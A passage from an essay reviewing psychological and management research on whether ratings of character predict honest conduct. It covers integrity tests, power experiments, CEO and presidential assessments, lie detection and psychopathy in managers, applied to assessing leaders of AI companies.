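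Observers' ratings have also predicted some more serious outcomes. Vazire and Mehl cite research on military training in which other people's ratings of personality disorders helped to predict early discharge, even after allowing for recruits' self-reports. The University of Toronto's *Reputation is key to predicting performance* describes a newer study of 455 South Korean military cadets, in which three fellow cadets rated each participant. The reputation those ratings captured was the most accurate predictor of success. Peers in a barracks see one another when they are tired, frightened or in trouble, so they may be unusually good informants.

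### What others know that the self does not

Simine Vazire proposed an explanation for these differences in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). Her self-other knowledge asymmetry model sorts traits by how visible they are to others and how much praise or blame they carry. People have direct access to their own thoughts and feelings, so they should be better judges of traits that others can't see, such as anxiety. They also have reasons to deceive themselves about traits that carry praise or blame, so others should judge those better. For a visible trait with little at stake, such as talkativeness, people should judge themselves about as well as others judge them.

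Her first test bore this out. According to the summary in *Unique predictive power of other‐rated personality* (Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues, 2019), friends' ratings predicted creativity better, students' own ratings predicted anxiety better, and neither predicted talkativeness better. The test did not directly cover agreeableness or conscientiousness. Later work suggests that other people tend to judge both traits better than the person does, though this depends on the outcome being predicted.

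Honesty is a difficult case for the model because it is both highly evaluative and hard to observe. The model therefore gives assessors good reason to distrust people's descriptions of their own honesty, but it does not imply that observers will judge honesty accurately.

Luan and colleagues followed 186 German children from age 12 to 29 and measured one outcome that is unusually close to character. At 29, participants reported how often in the past six years they had lied intentionally, broken a promise, stolen, dodged fares, damaged property or driven drunk. Those whose best friend had rated them more agreeable at 12 reported fewer such acts (a standardized coefficient of −0.28, after allowing for the child's own rating). Parents' ratings, at 12 or at 17, had no such predictive value.

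The finding that a friend's opinion of a 12-year-old helps predict stealing at 29 is remarkable and deserves some suspicion. Only 125 friends gave ratings, the study tested many combinations of trait, rater and outcome, and people who lie may not admit it. If friends' ratings really are more predictive than parents', a likely reason is that children misbehave in front of their friends and hide it from their parents. An executive's peers and subordinates might similarly see behaviour that she hides from her directors.

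Luan and colleagues also cite a study in which the average of three to eight friends' ratings of certain personality traits predicted how long people lived, and did so better than people's ratings of themselves. One friend's ratings did not predict it.

### Dishonest conduct

Psychologists who want to observe dishonesty directly usually use small games. In a typical one, each participant tosses a coin in private and wins money by reporting heads. Nobody can tell whether a given winner lied, but researchers can estimate how many did from the group's total. If 60% report heads when about 50% should have got it, then roughly 20% of the people who got tails lied (10 of every 50).

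*Who lies?* (2018) reanalyzed 16 studies of this kind, with 5,002 participants, to measure the link between personality and cheating more precisely. *Cheating to benefit others* (Thielmann, 2023) reports that Honesty-Humility is the basic trait most consistently linked to cheating. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) tested the honesty of 1,916 people twice, about five weeks apart, and confirmed the link. People's questionnaire answers about this trait are therefore related to whether they cheat, which Hartshorne and May had given some reason to doubt.

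But participants in such studies usually rate themselves, and they have no reason to fake because nobody is deciding whether to hire them. The sums are also small and the cheating is anonymous. An AI executive under assessment would face the opposite conditions.

Integrity tests come closer to real decisions, because employers give these questionnaires to job applicants, mostly for jobs that involve cash or goods. Some ask openly about attitudes to theft and past wrongdoing, while others measure traits such as dependability without mentioning theft. Both kinds are self-reports, but researchers have checked them against later behaviour at work far more often than they have checked any observer rating of honesty.

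Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt (1993) pooled 665 correlations in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. They estimated that integrity tests had a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance and 0.47 for predicting counterproductive behavior, such as theft, absenteeism and disciplinary trouble. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, estimated lower validities of 0.15 and 0.32 from 104 studies.

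The two teams disagreed mainly about which studies to trust. Much of the earlier evidence came from unpublished reports by companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge's team kept only studies that met professional standards for validating tests. Even among those, the validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies written by a test publisher and 0.12 in the others. Ones and her colleagues replied that the new analysis had excluded much sound evidence, and they objected to its statistical corrections.

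For assessing honesty, how the studies measured misconduct matters more than who wrote them. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the evidence came from company records and 0.11 when it came from other people. Self-reports probably exaggerate the validity, since people frank enough to admit loose views about theft are also frank enough to admit theft. Company records probably understate it, because most thieves don't get caught. The true validity is presumably between 0.15 and 0.42, and more studies of the same kind won't narrow that wide range much.

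Validity estimates came down for some other hiring methods as well as for integrity tests. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, summarized 85 years of hiring research, and their estimates became the standard ones. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) revised them in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

The revision concerns range restriction. If a firm hires only the applicants with the best scores, everyone it hires has a similar score, and the correlation between scores and performance shrinks. Researchers therefore adjust it upward to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But many studies tested existing employees hired on other grounds, whose scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would. Earlier researchers had often adjusted these correlations as if the scores varied much less. Sackett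 and colleagues removed the adjustments they considered unjustified.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews were the best predictor of job performance. The interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores each answer against a scale written in advance. An ordinary conversation, such as a founder sizing up a prospective trustee over dinner, predicts less than half as well. Structure is easy to add, so this is probably the most useful finding here for anyone who has to choose a director. But all of these figures are about job performance, so they can't show whether a candidate who interviews well is also good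 at hiding things.

### A validity of 0.3 among 100 people

Most of the figures that bear on an assessment of leaders fall between about 0.15 and 0.45, so 0.3 is a reasonable working number. Suppose an assessor rates 100 people and flags the 20 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that somebody later ranks all 100 by how they behaved and marks the worst 20. If ratings and behavior both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, the expected result is:

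| | Among the 20 who behave worst | Among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 13 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 67 |

The assessment catches 7 of the worst 20 people, 3 more than flagging 20 people at random would. It misses the other 13, and 13 of the 20 people it flags don't belong in the worst group. At a validity of 0.5, higher than any in Sackett's revised figures, it would catch about 9.

The results are slightly better than they look in the table, because the 13 people wrongly flagged tend to behave worse than the others outside the worst 20, and some only just missed being in that group. With a validity of 0.3, the average conduct of the flagged people would be worse than that of about two-thirds of the whole group. That is a weak reason to dismiss any one of them, and a weaker one if the concern is a single act.

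### Outcomes that remain untested

Connelly and Ones found enough studies to test observers' ratings against only three outcomes: first impressions on strangers, academic achievement and job performance. Other researchers have tested such ratings against everyday behavior, military discharge, length of life and self-reported misdeeds. No published study appears to have asked colleagues to rate senior people's honesty and then checked, over several years, whether those with low ratings deceived their boards, broke public commitments or hid risks.

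It is also unclear how far the existing results extend to bad character. Brian Connelly, who worked on the cadet study and the meta-analyses, said in a Rotman School of Management article that the cadet findings raise the question of whether reputation predicts equally well for negative traits. People display traits like the cadets' conscientiousness and agreeableness, and colleagues reward them, but someone who manipulates others has good reason to hide it from colleagues.

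The missing study, of whether ratings predict serious deception, would be difficult to do well. Serious deception is uncommon, and researchers would learn only about the cases that came to light. If directors distrust an executive, they check her figures more often and find more of whatever is there, while a colleague with a better reputation gets away with the same thing. Ratings would then seem to predict dishonesty partly because people had checked those with poor ratings more closely. To avoid this, somebody would have to check everyone equally thoroughly.

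Smaller, more frequent acts would make a more practical test. A company could record whether executives' statements to the board were accurate, whether they reported bad results on time, and which dated commitments they kept. Each executive would produce dozens of such acts in a few years, and by Epstein's argument their average would be far more predictable than a single scandal. However, someone who is careful about small disclosures may not be honest about an enormous one. Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another.

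## Whether the evidence carries over to people with great power

Nearly everyone in the studies described so far answered to a parent, teacher, manager or officer. The fourth premise is that ratings of character still predict conduct when a person, like the founder of a leading AI company, answers to hardly anyone.

Whether evidence about people's character still holds once they have great power depends partly on what power does to them. If power changes people, a rating of an executive's character from before her promotion may be out of date. If power only frees people to act as they already wanted to, the old rating becomes a better guide to her behavior, because fear of a superior no longer makes honest and dishonest people act alike.

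### Whether power changes people or reveals them

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Some students could raise the workers' pay, fine them or fire them, while others could only try to persuade them. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and wanted less to do with them socially. The workers were fictitious, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance.

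In a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh, students sat either in a professor's chair or in the visitor's chair across the desk, then divided tasks with another participant. In the professor's chair, students who usually keep track of favors left more of the work to the other person, while students who usually attend to other people's needs took on more themselves. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of such research, suggests that the holder's characteristics may determine whether power does good or harm.

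*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea with moral identity, the importance people attach to being fair, caring and so on. The researchers surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students. Some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and the rest about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, everyone would lose.

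Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. Feeling powerful also made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation and the others less alert.

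This is about the most encouraging result there is for an assessor, because the students' character affected their behavior only when they felt powerful. But 102 students is a small sample for detecting that kind of pattern, and the participants rated their own moral identity with no reason to exaggerate it. They also only remembered having power, and feelings of power don't always affect behavior. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive pose made the 42 people in their experiment feel powerful, take more risks and undergo hormonal changes. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested the pose on 200 people and found that it made them feel powerful, but found no effect on risk-taking or hormones.

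Experiments that give people real power over money are more convincing. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis let leaders set the payouts for themselves and their followers, and leaders could earn more by shrinking the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more payout options. A second experiment with 240 people also measured the leaders' honesty and followed their decisions over time. The more honest leaders took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

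In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) gave each leader one or three followers and a choice of three or four payouts. Leaders with three followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way than leaders with one. This is surprising because psychologists have long treated moral reasoning as a stable ability that develops slowly.

If these results hold outside the laboratory, ratings could still rank leaders in roughly the right order while being too optimistic about all of them. An executive who was more honest than her peers as a manager would probably still be more honest than most chief executives, but less honest than she used to be. A board could therefore use the ratings to choose between two candidates, but not to decide whether its only candidate is honest enough, because it would be judging her by a standard from ordinary jobs. That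 board would also have to repeat the assessment after she took office.

### Assessments of chief executives

Most research on executives is about whether they make money. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) used 316 assessments of candidates for chief executive, which the consulting firm ghSMART carried out for private equity investors between 2000 and 2006. Each cost the investor more than $10,000. An interviewer spent four hours going through the candidate's life from childhood onward, asking for specific examples of what they did in every job, and then graded the candidate on 30 characteristics.

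The companies hired or kept 224 of the candidates, and Kaplan and colleagues compared these candidates' grades with their later performance. In buyouts, where investors purchase an established company, persistence, efficiency and initiative predicted success. The investors judged that 93% of the chief executives with the top score for efficiency had succeeded, compared with 50% of the others. That comparison covers only 32 people, but it shows that a structured interview can reveal something useful about people at this level.

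The grades for integrity revealed much less. ghSMART defined integrity as not cutting corners ethically, earning trust and keeping confidences. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average candidate scored 3.6, the highest average for any of the 30 characteristics. With nearly everyone graded so high, the grades couldn't separate candidates very well. They did not predict success in buyouts or start-ups on any of the three measures the researchers tried. They may still have predicted honesty, which nobody measured.

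Kaplan and colleagues considered whether candidates had faked their answers, and argued that any faking must have been limited because the assessments predicted performance. This is a fair defense of the grades for persistence, but not of the grades for integrity, which predicted nothing and depended on candidates' own stories about their past.

Another of the 30 characteristics, "commitments", comes close to one part of honesty. ghSMART defined it as keeping written and spoken agreements regardless of the personal consequences. In buyouts, chief executives who scored higher on it were more successful. In start-ups backed by venture capital, they were less successful on two of the three measures.

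Kaplan and colleagues speculate that the head of a young company has many jobs to do and mustn't get stuck on one. A less charitable explanation is that some start-ups do well by breaking promises. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers ran 180 such comparisons (30 characteristics, three measures and two kinds of company). In any case, investors who select for success can't be relied on to select people who keep their word.

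Investors and boards also seem to favor candidates with good interpersonal skills. In the 2012 data, these skills helped candidates get the job about as much as skill at getting things done, though they predicted performance less well. IGM, a research center at the University of Chicago, describes a follow-up with more than 2,600 assessments of candidates for various executive posts (IGM 2016). Those with better interpersonal skills were again more likely to get the job.

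### Legal records and other traces

An assessor can avoid relying on candidates' accounts of themselves by looking at evidence that wasn't produced for the assessment, such as legal records and purchases. *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) examined whether chief executives and chief financial officers had broken the law in their private lives and whether they owned luxury goods. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit financial reporting fraud. Executives who owned luxury goods were not themselves more likely to commit fraud, but other people in their companies were.

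The finding about legal records is the most relevant one here, because the outcome studied was serious dishonesty by people at the top of real companies. The records predate the fraud, so knowledge of the fraud could not have influenced them. The finding also counts against the strictest reading of Hartshorne and May, who thought honesty was mostly specific to the situation, because a private offense has little in common with falsifying accounts.

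Checking legal records also costs little, and a person's charm can't change the result. But the check provides little information about the many executives with clean records, and researchers can count only the frauds that someone discovered. Even a large increase in relative risk can leave the absolute risk low. Whether an old conviction should affect someone's career is a separate question.

Other researchers have tried to infer executives' personalities from public information. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick scored the narcissism of 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They used the size and prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report, his prominence in press releases, how often he said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic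 leaders made more and larger acquisitions, and their results varied more, but on average they did no better or worse than other companies.

Such traces are ingenious but ambiguous. A large pay gap may mean that an executive is vain, or that he has a weak board or a very junior deputy. The use of "I" has since turned out to be a poor clue to narcissism. Angela Carey and colleagues (2015) measured both in more than 4,800 people and found a correlation close to zero. Chatterjee and Hambrick combined several indicators, so their index may still work without the pronouns. Still, the pronoun measure looked sensible for years, and was used on real chief executives, before anyone checked it properly.

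### Historians' ratings of presidents

The closest thing to a full-scale test with very powerful people is a set of personality ratings of American presidents. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, who answered 596 questions about the president or presidents they knew best. They produced 177 ratings, an average of about four for each president. The researchers asked them to describe each man as he was in the five years before he became president, to keep events in office from affecting the ratings.

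*Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) used the answers to estimate two groups of traits associated with psychopathy. One is boldness, which includes social dominance and freedom from anxiety. The other is impulsive antisociality, which includes manipulativeness, self-centeredness, poor self-control and a habit of blaming others. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) used the same answers to estimate grandiose narcissism, which is flamboyant and domineering, and vulnerable narcissism, which is fragile and withdrawn.

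Agreement between two experts on the same president was 0.68 for grandiose narcissism and 0.56 for boldness, but only 0.34 for impulsive antisociality and 0.33 for vulnerable narcissism. As with ratings of ordinary people, agreement was highest for the most visible traits. On the less visible traits, biographers agreed about as much as friends rating friends do, even though biographers have letters, diaries and decades of research. Biographers also read the same archives and each other's books, so some of their agreement is probably shared error.

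Other historians rated bolder presidents more highly. In a 2009 poll, boldness accounted for 3.6% of the variation in ratings of overall performance (a correlation of about 0.19) and 6.4% of the variation in ratings of persuasiveness. It had no clear connection with moral conduct. Impulsive antisociality is more relevant than boldness to assessing honesty, but how well it predicted bad conduct depended heavily on who had judged the conduct.

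| Outcome | Who supplied the judgment | Variation that impulsive antisociality accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character (stealing, cheating, bullying, affairs and so on) | The same experts | About 70% |
| Tolerating unethical conduct by subordinates | The same experts | 17% |
| Impeachment resolutions in Congress | The historical record | 9% |
| Integrity | 238 anonymous historians | No significant link |

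The 70% is far too high to believe, because an expert who thinks a president was a scoundrel will mark him as manipulative on one page of the questionnaire and as a cheat on another. The 9% for impeachment resolutions is more believable. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, close to the working figure of 0.3 for ordinary people. But an impeachment resolution also reflects how many enemies a president had in Congress. A scale closely related to impulsive antisociality predicted the anonymous historians' rankings of integrity, but it accounted for only 2.9% of the variation.

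The results for narcissism were similar. Grandiose narcissism accounted for 11% of the variation in the same experts' ratings of unethical behavior, but only 2.3% of the variation in impeachment resolutions. It accounted for 23% of the variation in actual impeachment proceedings, but that result depends on very few presidents. None of the measures of narcissism predicted whether the president or his senior officials had been involved in a scandal over illegal acts. Ulysses Grant and Warren Harding, who presided over two of the most corrupt administrations in American history, both scored below the average president for grandiose narcissism. Historians mostly blame them for trusting crooked friends, a kind of failure that an assessment of a leader's own character could easily miss.

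The harm associated with grandiose narcissism in presidents seems to have come from antagonism rather than showmanship. When Watts and colleagues controlled for agreeableness, narcissism no longer predicted the bad outcomes, and when they controlled for extraversion, it no longer predicted most of the good ones. An assessor should therefore not treat a founder's love of being on stage as a warning sign.

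The most serious doubt about all these results is that the experts knew how each presidency had ended. A biographer of Richard Nixon can hardly describe him as he seemed in 1968 without thinking of Watergate. Lilienfeld and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that this explains their findings about boldness. The experts didn't know they were rating anything connected with psychopathy, and boldness predicted results that few people would associate with it, such as good relations with Congress. The findings also held up when the researchers removed the eight historians who had supplied both kinds of rating, and they partly held up in two British polls.

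Those checks address individual historians who contradict or repeat themselves, but not a reputation that all historians, British and American, have absorbed. Polls of presidential greatness correlate with one another at about 0.9, and, oddly, being assassinated improves a president's standing in them about as much as five years in office. If an opinion shared across the profession influences both the personality ratings and the verdicts on performance, the two will correlate even when researchers use separate raters for each.

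Unlike a historian, an assessor of living executives can collect ratings before the outcome is known. But she still has to keep past outcomes from influencing the ratings, because informants will remember a leader differently after a company's great success or a public quarrel. Ratings collected and sealed before such events are better evidence than ratings collected afterward.

### Ratings by language models

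A language model can produce a personality profile of any well-known executive in seconds, without the executive's consent. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024), Xubo Cao and Michal Kosinski had GPT-4 rate 226 public figures on the Big Five personality traits. Its ratings correlated with the average ratings given by 600 people at between 0.76 and 0.87, depending on the trait.

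The agreement is impressive, but most of the 600 people had never met the public figures either. The study shows that a model can reproduce a famous person's reputation, and executives pay press offices to improve theirs. In an earlier study of the same public figures, Cao and Kosinski predicted the public's ratings from the way GPT-3 represented each name. When they controlled for demographics and for how likable people found each figure, the predictions became noticeably less accurate, so the model had partly picked up a general halo effect.

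Models do less well when the standard is something other than reputation. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had models infer Facebook users' personalities from their posts, and the inferences had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' self-descriptions. Those users had at least written their own posts, whereas a chief executive's speeches and letters to shareholders are often the work of several other people, including lawyers.

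Models have improved a lot since these studies, but a better model would still learn from the same press coverage. It would also have the historians' problem of hindsight, in a worse form. Telling a model to rate a disgraced executive only on what people knew before the scandal doesn't remove the scandal from its training data, and hiding the name may not help if the model can identify the executive from the career. Asking the same model twenty times can't replace asking twenty informants, because the model's answers all draw on the same sources.

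In a fair test, a model would rate executives now from a fixed set of documents, and researchers would compare the ratings with the executives' conduct over the next several years. None of these studies of language models tried to predict conduct. Until such a test succeeds, a model's rating of an executive's honesty is best treated as a summary of the press coverage.

### Few cases, all of them survivors

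Even all the American presidents together are a small sample. If the true correlation between a rating and some kind of conduct were 0.3, a study of 42 presidents could easily produce an estimate anywhere from zero to about 0.55.

Presidents and chief executives have also been selected through a long competition. Presidents scored much higher than the general population on grandiose narcissism and somewhat higher on boldness, but about the same on impulsive antisociality. Most people whose dishonesty was discovered early have dropped out. Those who remain are either fairly honest or good at not getting caught, and their colleagues may find it hard to tell which.

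This is the same range restriction that affects hiring studies, and it makes ratings less useful. Suppose a rating correlates at 0.3 with conduct among people in general, but leaders' ratings vary only 60% as much as everyone else's. The standard correction, applied in reverse, gives a correlation of about 0.19 among leaders. The rating would put 56 of every 100 leaders on the correct side of the median, compared with 60 of every 100 people in the general population.

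Power might make ratings of character more predictive, if it brings out differences in character as DeCelles and colleagues found. But selection almost certainly makes them less predictive, and the evidence for the gain comes from a few small experiments. Ratings of leaders' character probably predict their conduct somewhat less well than the same ratings would for ordinary employees. The evidence from legal records and impeachment resolutions makes it likely that they still have some predictive value.

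None of the outcomes researchers have tested is much like control over very capable AI. In the experiment by Giurge and colleagues, for example, someone with a lot of power had three followers. A president who wants to do something illegal needs officials, soldiers or lawyers to help, and any of them can refuse or tell a newspaper. A chief executive who falsifies accounts has to get them past a finance department. Someone with enough capable AI systems might need far fewer people, and could be tempted by things that no earlier executive had within reach.

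So the most useful evidence about a particular leader is probably how they behaved the last time nobody could say no to them. Many AI executives have been in that position, for example at an earlier company with a compliant board or while holding most of the votes. An assessor can ask the people who were there what the executive did with that freedom, and especially whether the executive told them things they couldn't have found out themselves.

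## Whether manipulative leaders can be detected

An assessor can ask people what an executive did when nobody could refuse her, but this works only if they noticed it and are willing to talk. The fifth premise is that an assessment still works on someone who is trying to defeat it. Manipulative people can interfere with every kind of evidence an assessor uses. They can give false answers on a questionnaire, charm an interviewer, behave well in front of directors and badly in front of staff, and push critics out before anyone asks those critics for their opinion.

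### Questionnaires

Most research on dark traits relies on self-ratings. Narcissistic people will often call themselves arrogant in an anonymous study, but probably not when their job depends on the answer.

After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the management professor Michael Watkins proposed psychological fitness tests for the heads of AI companies, modeled on those for people who control nuclear weapons. In his sample test, published in IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), people rate how often statements such as "I seldom think about the effects of my actions on others" apply to them. A manipulative executive would answer "never". People also score worse if they worry a lot about making mistakes, which is arguably a good quality in someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Watkins offered the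 list only as an illustration and noted that trained psychologists assess the people who control nuclear weapons, but a manipulative executive could also deceive a psychologist in an interview.

Even ordinary job applicants give flattering answers on personality tests. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006), Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants, enough to move an average person above about two-thirds of the group. The ranking wouldn't change if everyone exaggerated equally, but dishonest people presumably exaggerate more, so a questionnaire about honesty is least accurate for the people an assessor most wants to find.

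Some tests try to prevent faking by making people choose between equally flattering statements, such as "I keep my promises" and "I work hard". This makes faking harder, but Jane Phillips and Chet Robie reported in *Can a Computer Outfake a Human?* (2024) that GPT-4 was good at giving the answers an employer would want, even in this format. The head of an AI company could easily get help from such a model.

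### Interviews

An interviewer can ask follow-up questions but still has to judge whether the answers are true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to assume that others are telling the truth.

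Assuming that people are telling the truth causes more errors in these experiments than in ordinary life, because about half the statements in the experiments were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzed the results to account for this. If only one statement in ten were a lie, judges with the same habits would be right about 60% of the time, though they would still miss more than half of the lies.

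The judges had no special training and had never met the speakers, so the 54% figure applies better to a director meeting a candidate for the first time than to a director who has worked with her for years and can check her numbers.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people looked more deceptive when they badly wanted others to believe them, so an honest executive fighting for her job may look dishonest. They argue that people expect liars to be anxious and ashamed. Someone who lies without shame won't match that expectation.

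Looking for particular signs of lying helps little. *I Told You So!* cites an analysis of 158 possible signs, nearly three-quarters of which had no connection with lying. What people say is somewhat more informative than how they look, since liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. Researchers dispute how useful these verbal signs are. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* puts the theoretical limit for combining them at about 70% accuracy, and cites simulations in which a slight bias toward publishing positive results could explain all the evidence for them.

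In *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) acknowledge that verbal lie detection has no cut-off points, so an interviewer can't know how little detail should count as suspicious. Even if there were a cut-off, a chief executive who has told the same story to a hundred investors would have plenty of details ready.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 people to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. An interviewer should therefore spend the interview collecting statements that somebody can check, such as what an executive told the board and when.

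Most people with dark traits are not especially gifted manipulators. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, had a correlation of 0.06 with narcissism, −0.09 with Machiavellianism and −0.23 with psychopathy. But these are averages. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, notes that a small number of deceivers are convincing liars. Competition for top jobs may favor them, since clumsy manipulators probably don't often get to run large companies.

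### Charm that fades and critics who leave

Colleagues have more time than an interviewer to see through someone. Delroy Paulhus had students meet in small groups seven times for *Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Adaptiveness of Trait Self-Enhancement* (1998). Students who had an inflated view of themselves, a central feature of narcissism, made a good impression on the others at the first meeting but a bad one by the last.

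Scientific American's *Why Do Narcissists Lose Popularity Over Time?* describes a later study of 311 students that divided narcissism into admiration (promoting oneself) and rivalry (attacking people who threaten one's self-image). Self-promotion can win people over quickly, before the hostility shows.

This is another reason to prefer informants who have known the executive for a long time. But the students had to stay in the same group, whereas a chief executive can keep finding new admirers. In a company that doubles in size every year, at least half the staff have known the chief executive for less than a year. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond narcissism, since a patient Machiavellian might keep up a good impression for much longer.

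Employees of abusive bosses often find another job instead of blowing the whistle, according to Medical Xpress (2018). *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad* cites research in which managers with narcissistic and psychopathic tendencies bullied subordinates and held back their careers, so employees who stay have good reason to keep quiet.

Suppose 8 of an executive's 20 subordinates have seen her lie, and 6 of those 8 leave while everyone else stays. Only 2 of the remaining 14 are witnesses. An assessor who picks 5 of the 14 at random has about a 40% chance of finding no witness. If he had picked 5 of the original 20, that chance would have been about 5%.

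The assessor should start from a list of everyone who ever reported to the executive, including people who left after a few months, and choose informants from it himself. This takes little effort, and the executive can't do much to defeat it with charm. She could still frighten former employees, but she has less power over them than over current ones.

### Ratings from above and below

Dark traits such as narcissism seem to help people become leaders more than they help them lead well. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis, found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders, mainly because they are extraverted, but no more likely to be effective. Narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective, but their superiors, peers and subordinates did not rate them that way.

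*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, combined 92 studies, according to Iowa State University (2018). It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms added that employees strongly disliked such leaders. Subordinates apparently notice something the people who decide promotions either miss or don't mind. Landay and Harms concluded that companies are failing to screen out men with these tendencies.

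Landay and Harms found that women with psychopathic tendencies, unlike men with them, got lower ratings for effectiveness. They think people tolerate behavior in men that they punish in women. An assessor who relies on ratings could therefore treat a ruthless man more leniently than an equally ruthless woman.

It is less clear how well subordinates can judge dark traits themselves. In *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX*, employees rated their supervisors on four statements for each trait. Answers to the four statements on Machiavellianism were closely correlated, but that could be a halo effect, and it doesn't show whether two employees would agree about the same boss. The experts who rated American presidents agreed only weakly on the group of traits that includes manipulativeness.

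When an honest executive closes a failing department, directors may praise her while her subordinates complain about her. A gap between the two groups' opinions is therefore not enough to show manipulation. Differences between ratings are also less reliable than the ratings themselves.

For example, suppose five directors and five subordinates rate a leader, each group's average has a reliability of 0.67, and the two averages correlate at 0.4. If the averages have equal variance, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.67 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.45. The difference is less reliable than either average because subtraction removes much of what the groups agree on and leaves the errors of both, so a large gap is a poor basis for a score.

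### Psychopathy in seven companies

Companies sometimes promote people even after colleagues have reported a problem with them. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 managers and other professionals whom seven companies in the United States had picked for management training. Paul Babiak, a consultant to all seven, scored each person on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which psychologists use mostly with prisoners. The assessor gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as pathological lying, lack of remorse and impulsivity, based on an interview and records. The usual research threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40, and male offenders average about 22.

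Four-fifths of the professionals scored 3 or less, but eight (3.9%) scored 30 or more. Babiak and colleagues also converted the scores to the scale of a shorter checklist that other researchers had used on the general public. On that scale, 3% of the professionals reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2% of the public.

The study can't support the claim that about one chief executive in 25 is a psychopath, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that. Only 21 of the 203 participants ran a company or a division, the companies were not a random sample, and one person did all the scoring. Even in a random sample, eight cases among 203 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

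The study's results on what colleagues noticed are more useful. The companies already had anonymous ratings of 140 of these people, each rated by five to ten colleagues, and performance appraisals for most of them, usually by their immediate boss.

| Rating | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
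| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Coworkers thought people with high psychopathy scores were good talkers and bad teammates, and their bosses thought they did poor work. Yet the companies were just as likely to regard them as future leaders. Babiak and colleagues take this as evidence that such people can manipulate decision makers into overlooking bad reviews. That may be true, but psychopathy scores had almost no correlation with rank (0.02), so the traits seem neither to have helped nor harmed careers overall. The results would look the same if the companies had ignored their own reviews.

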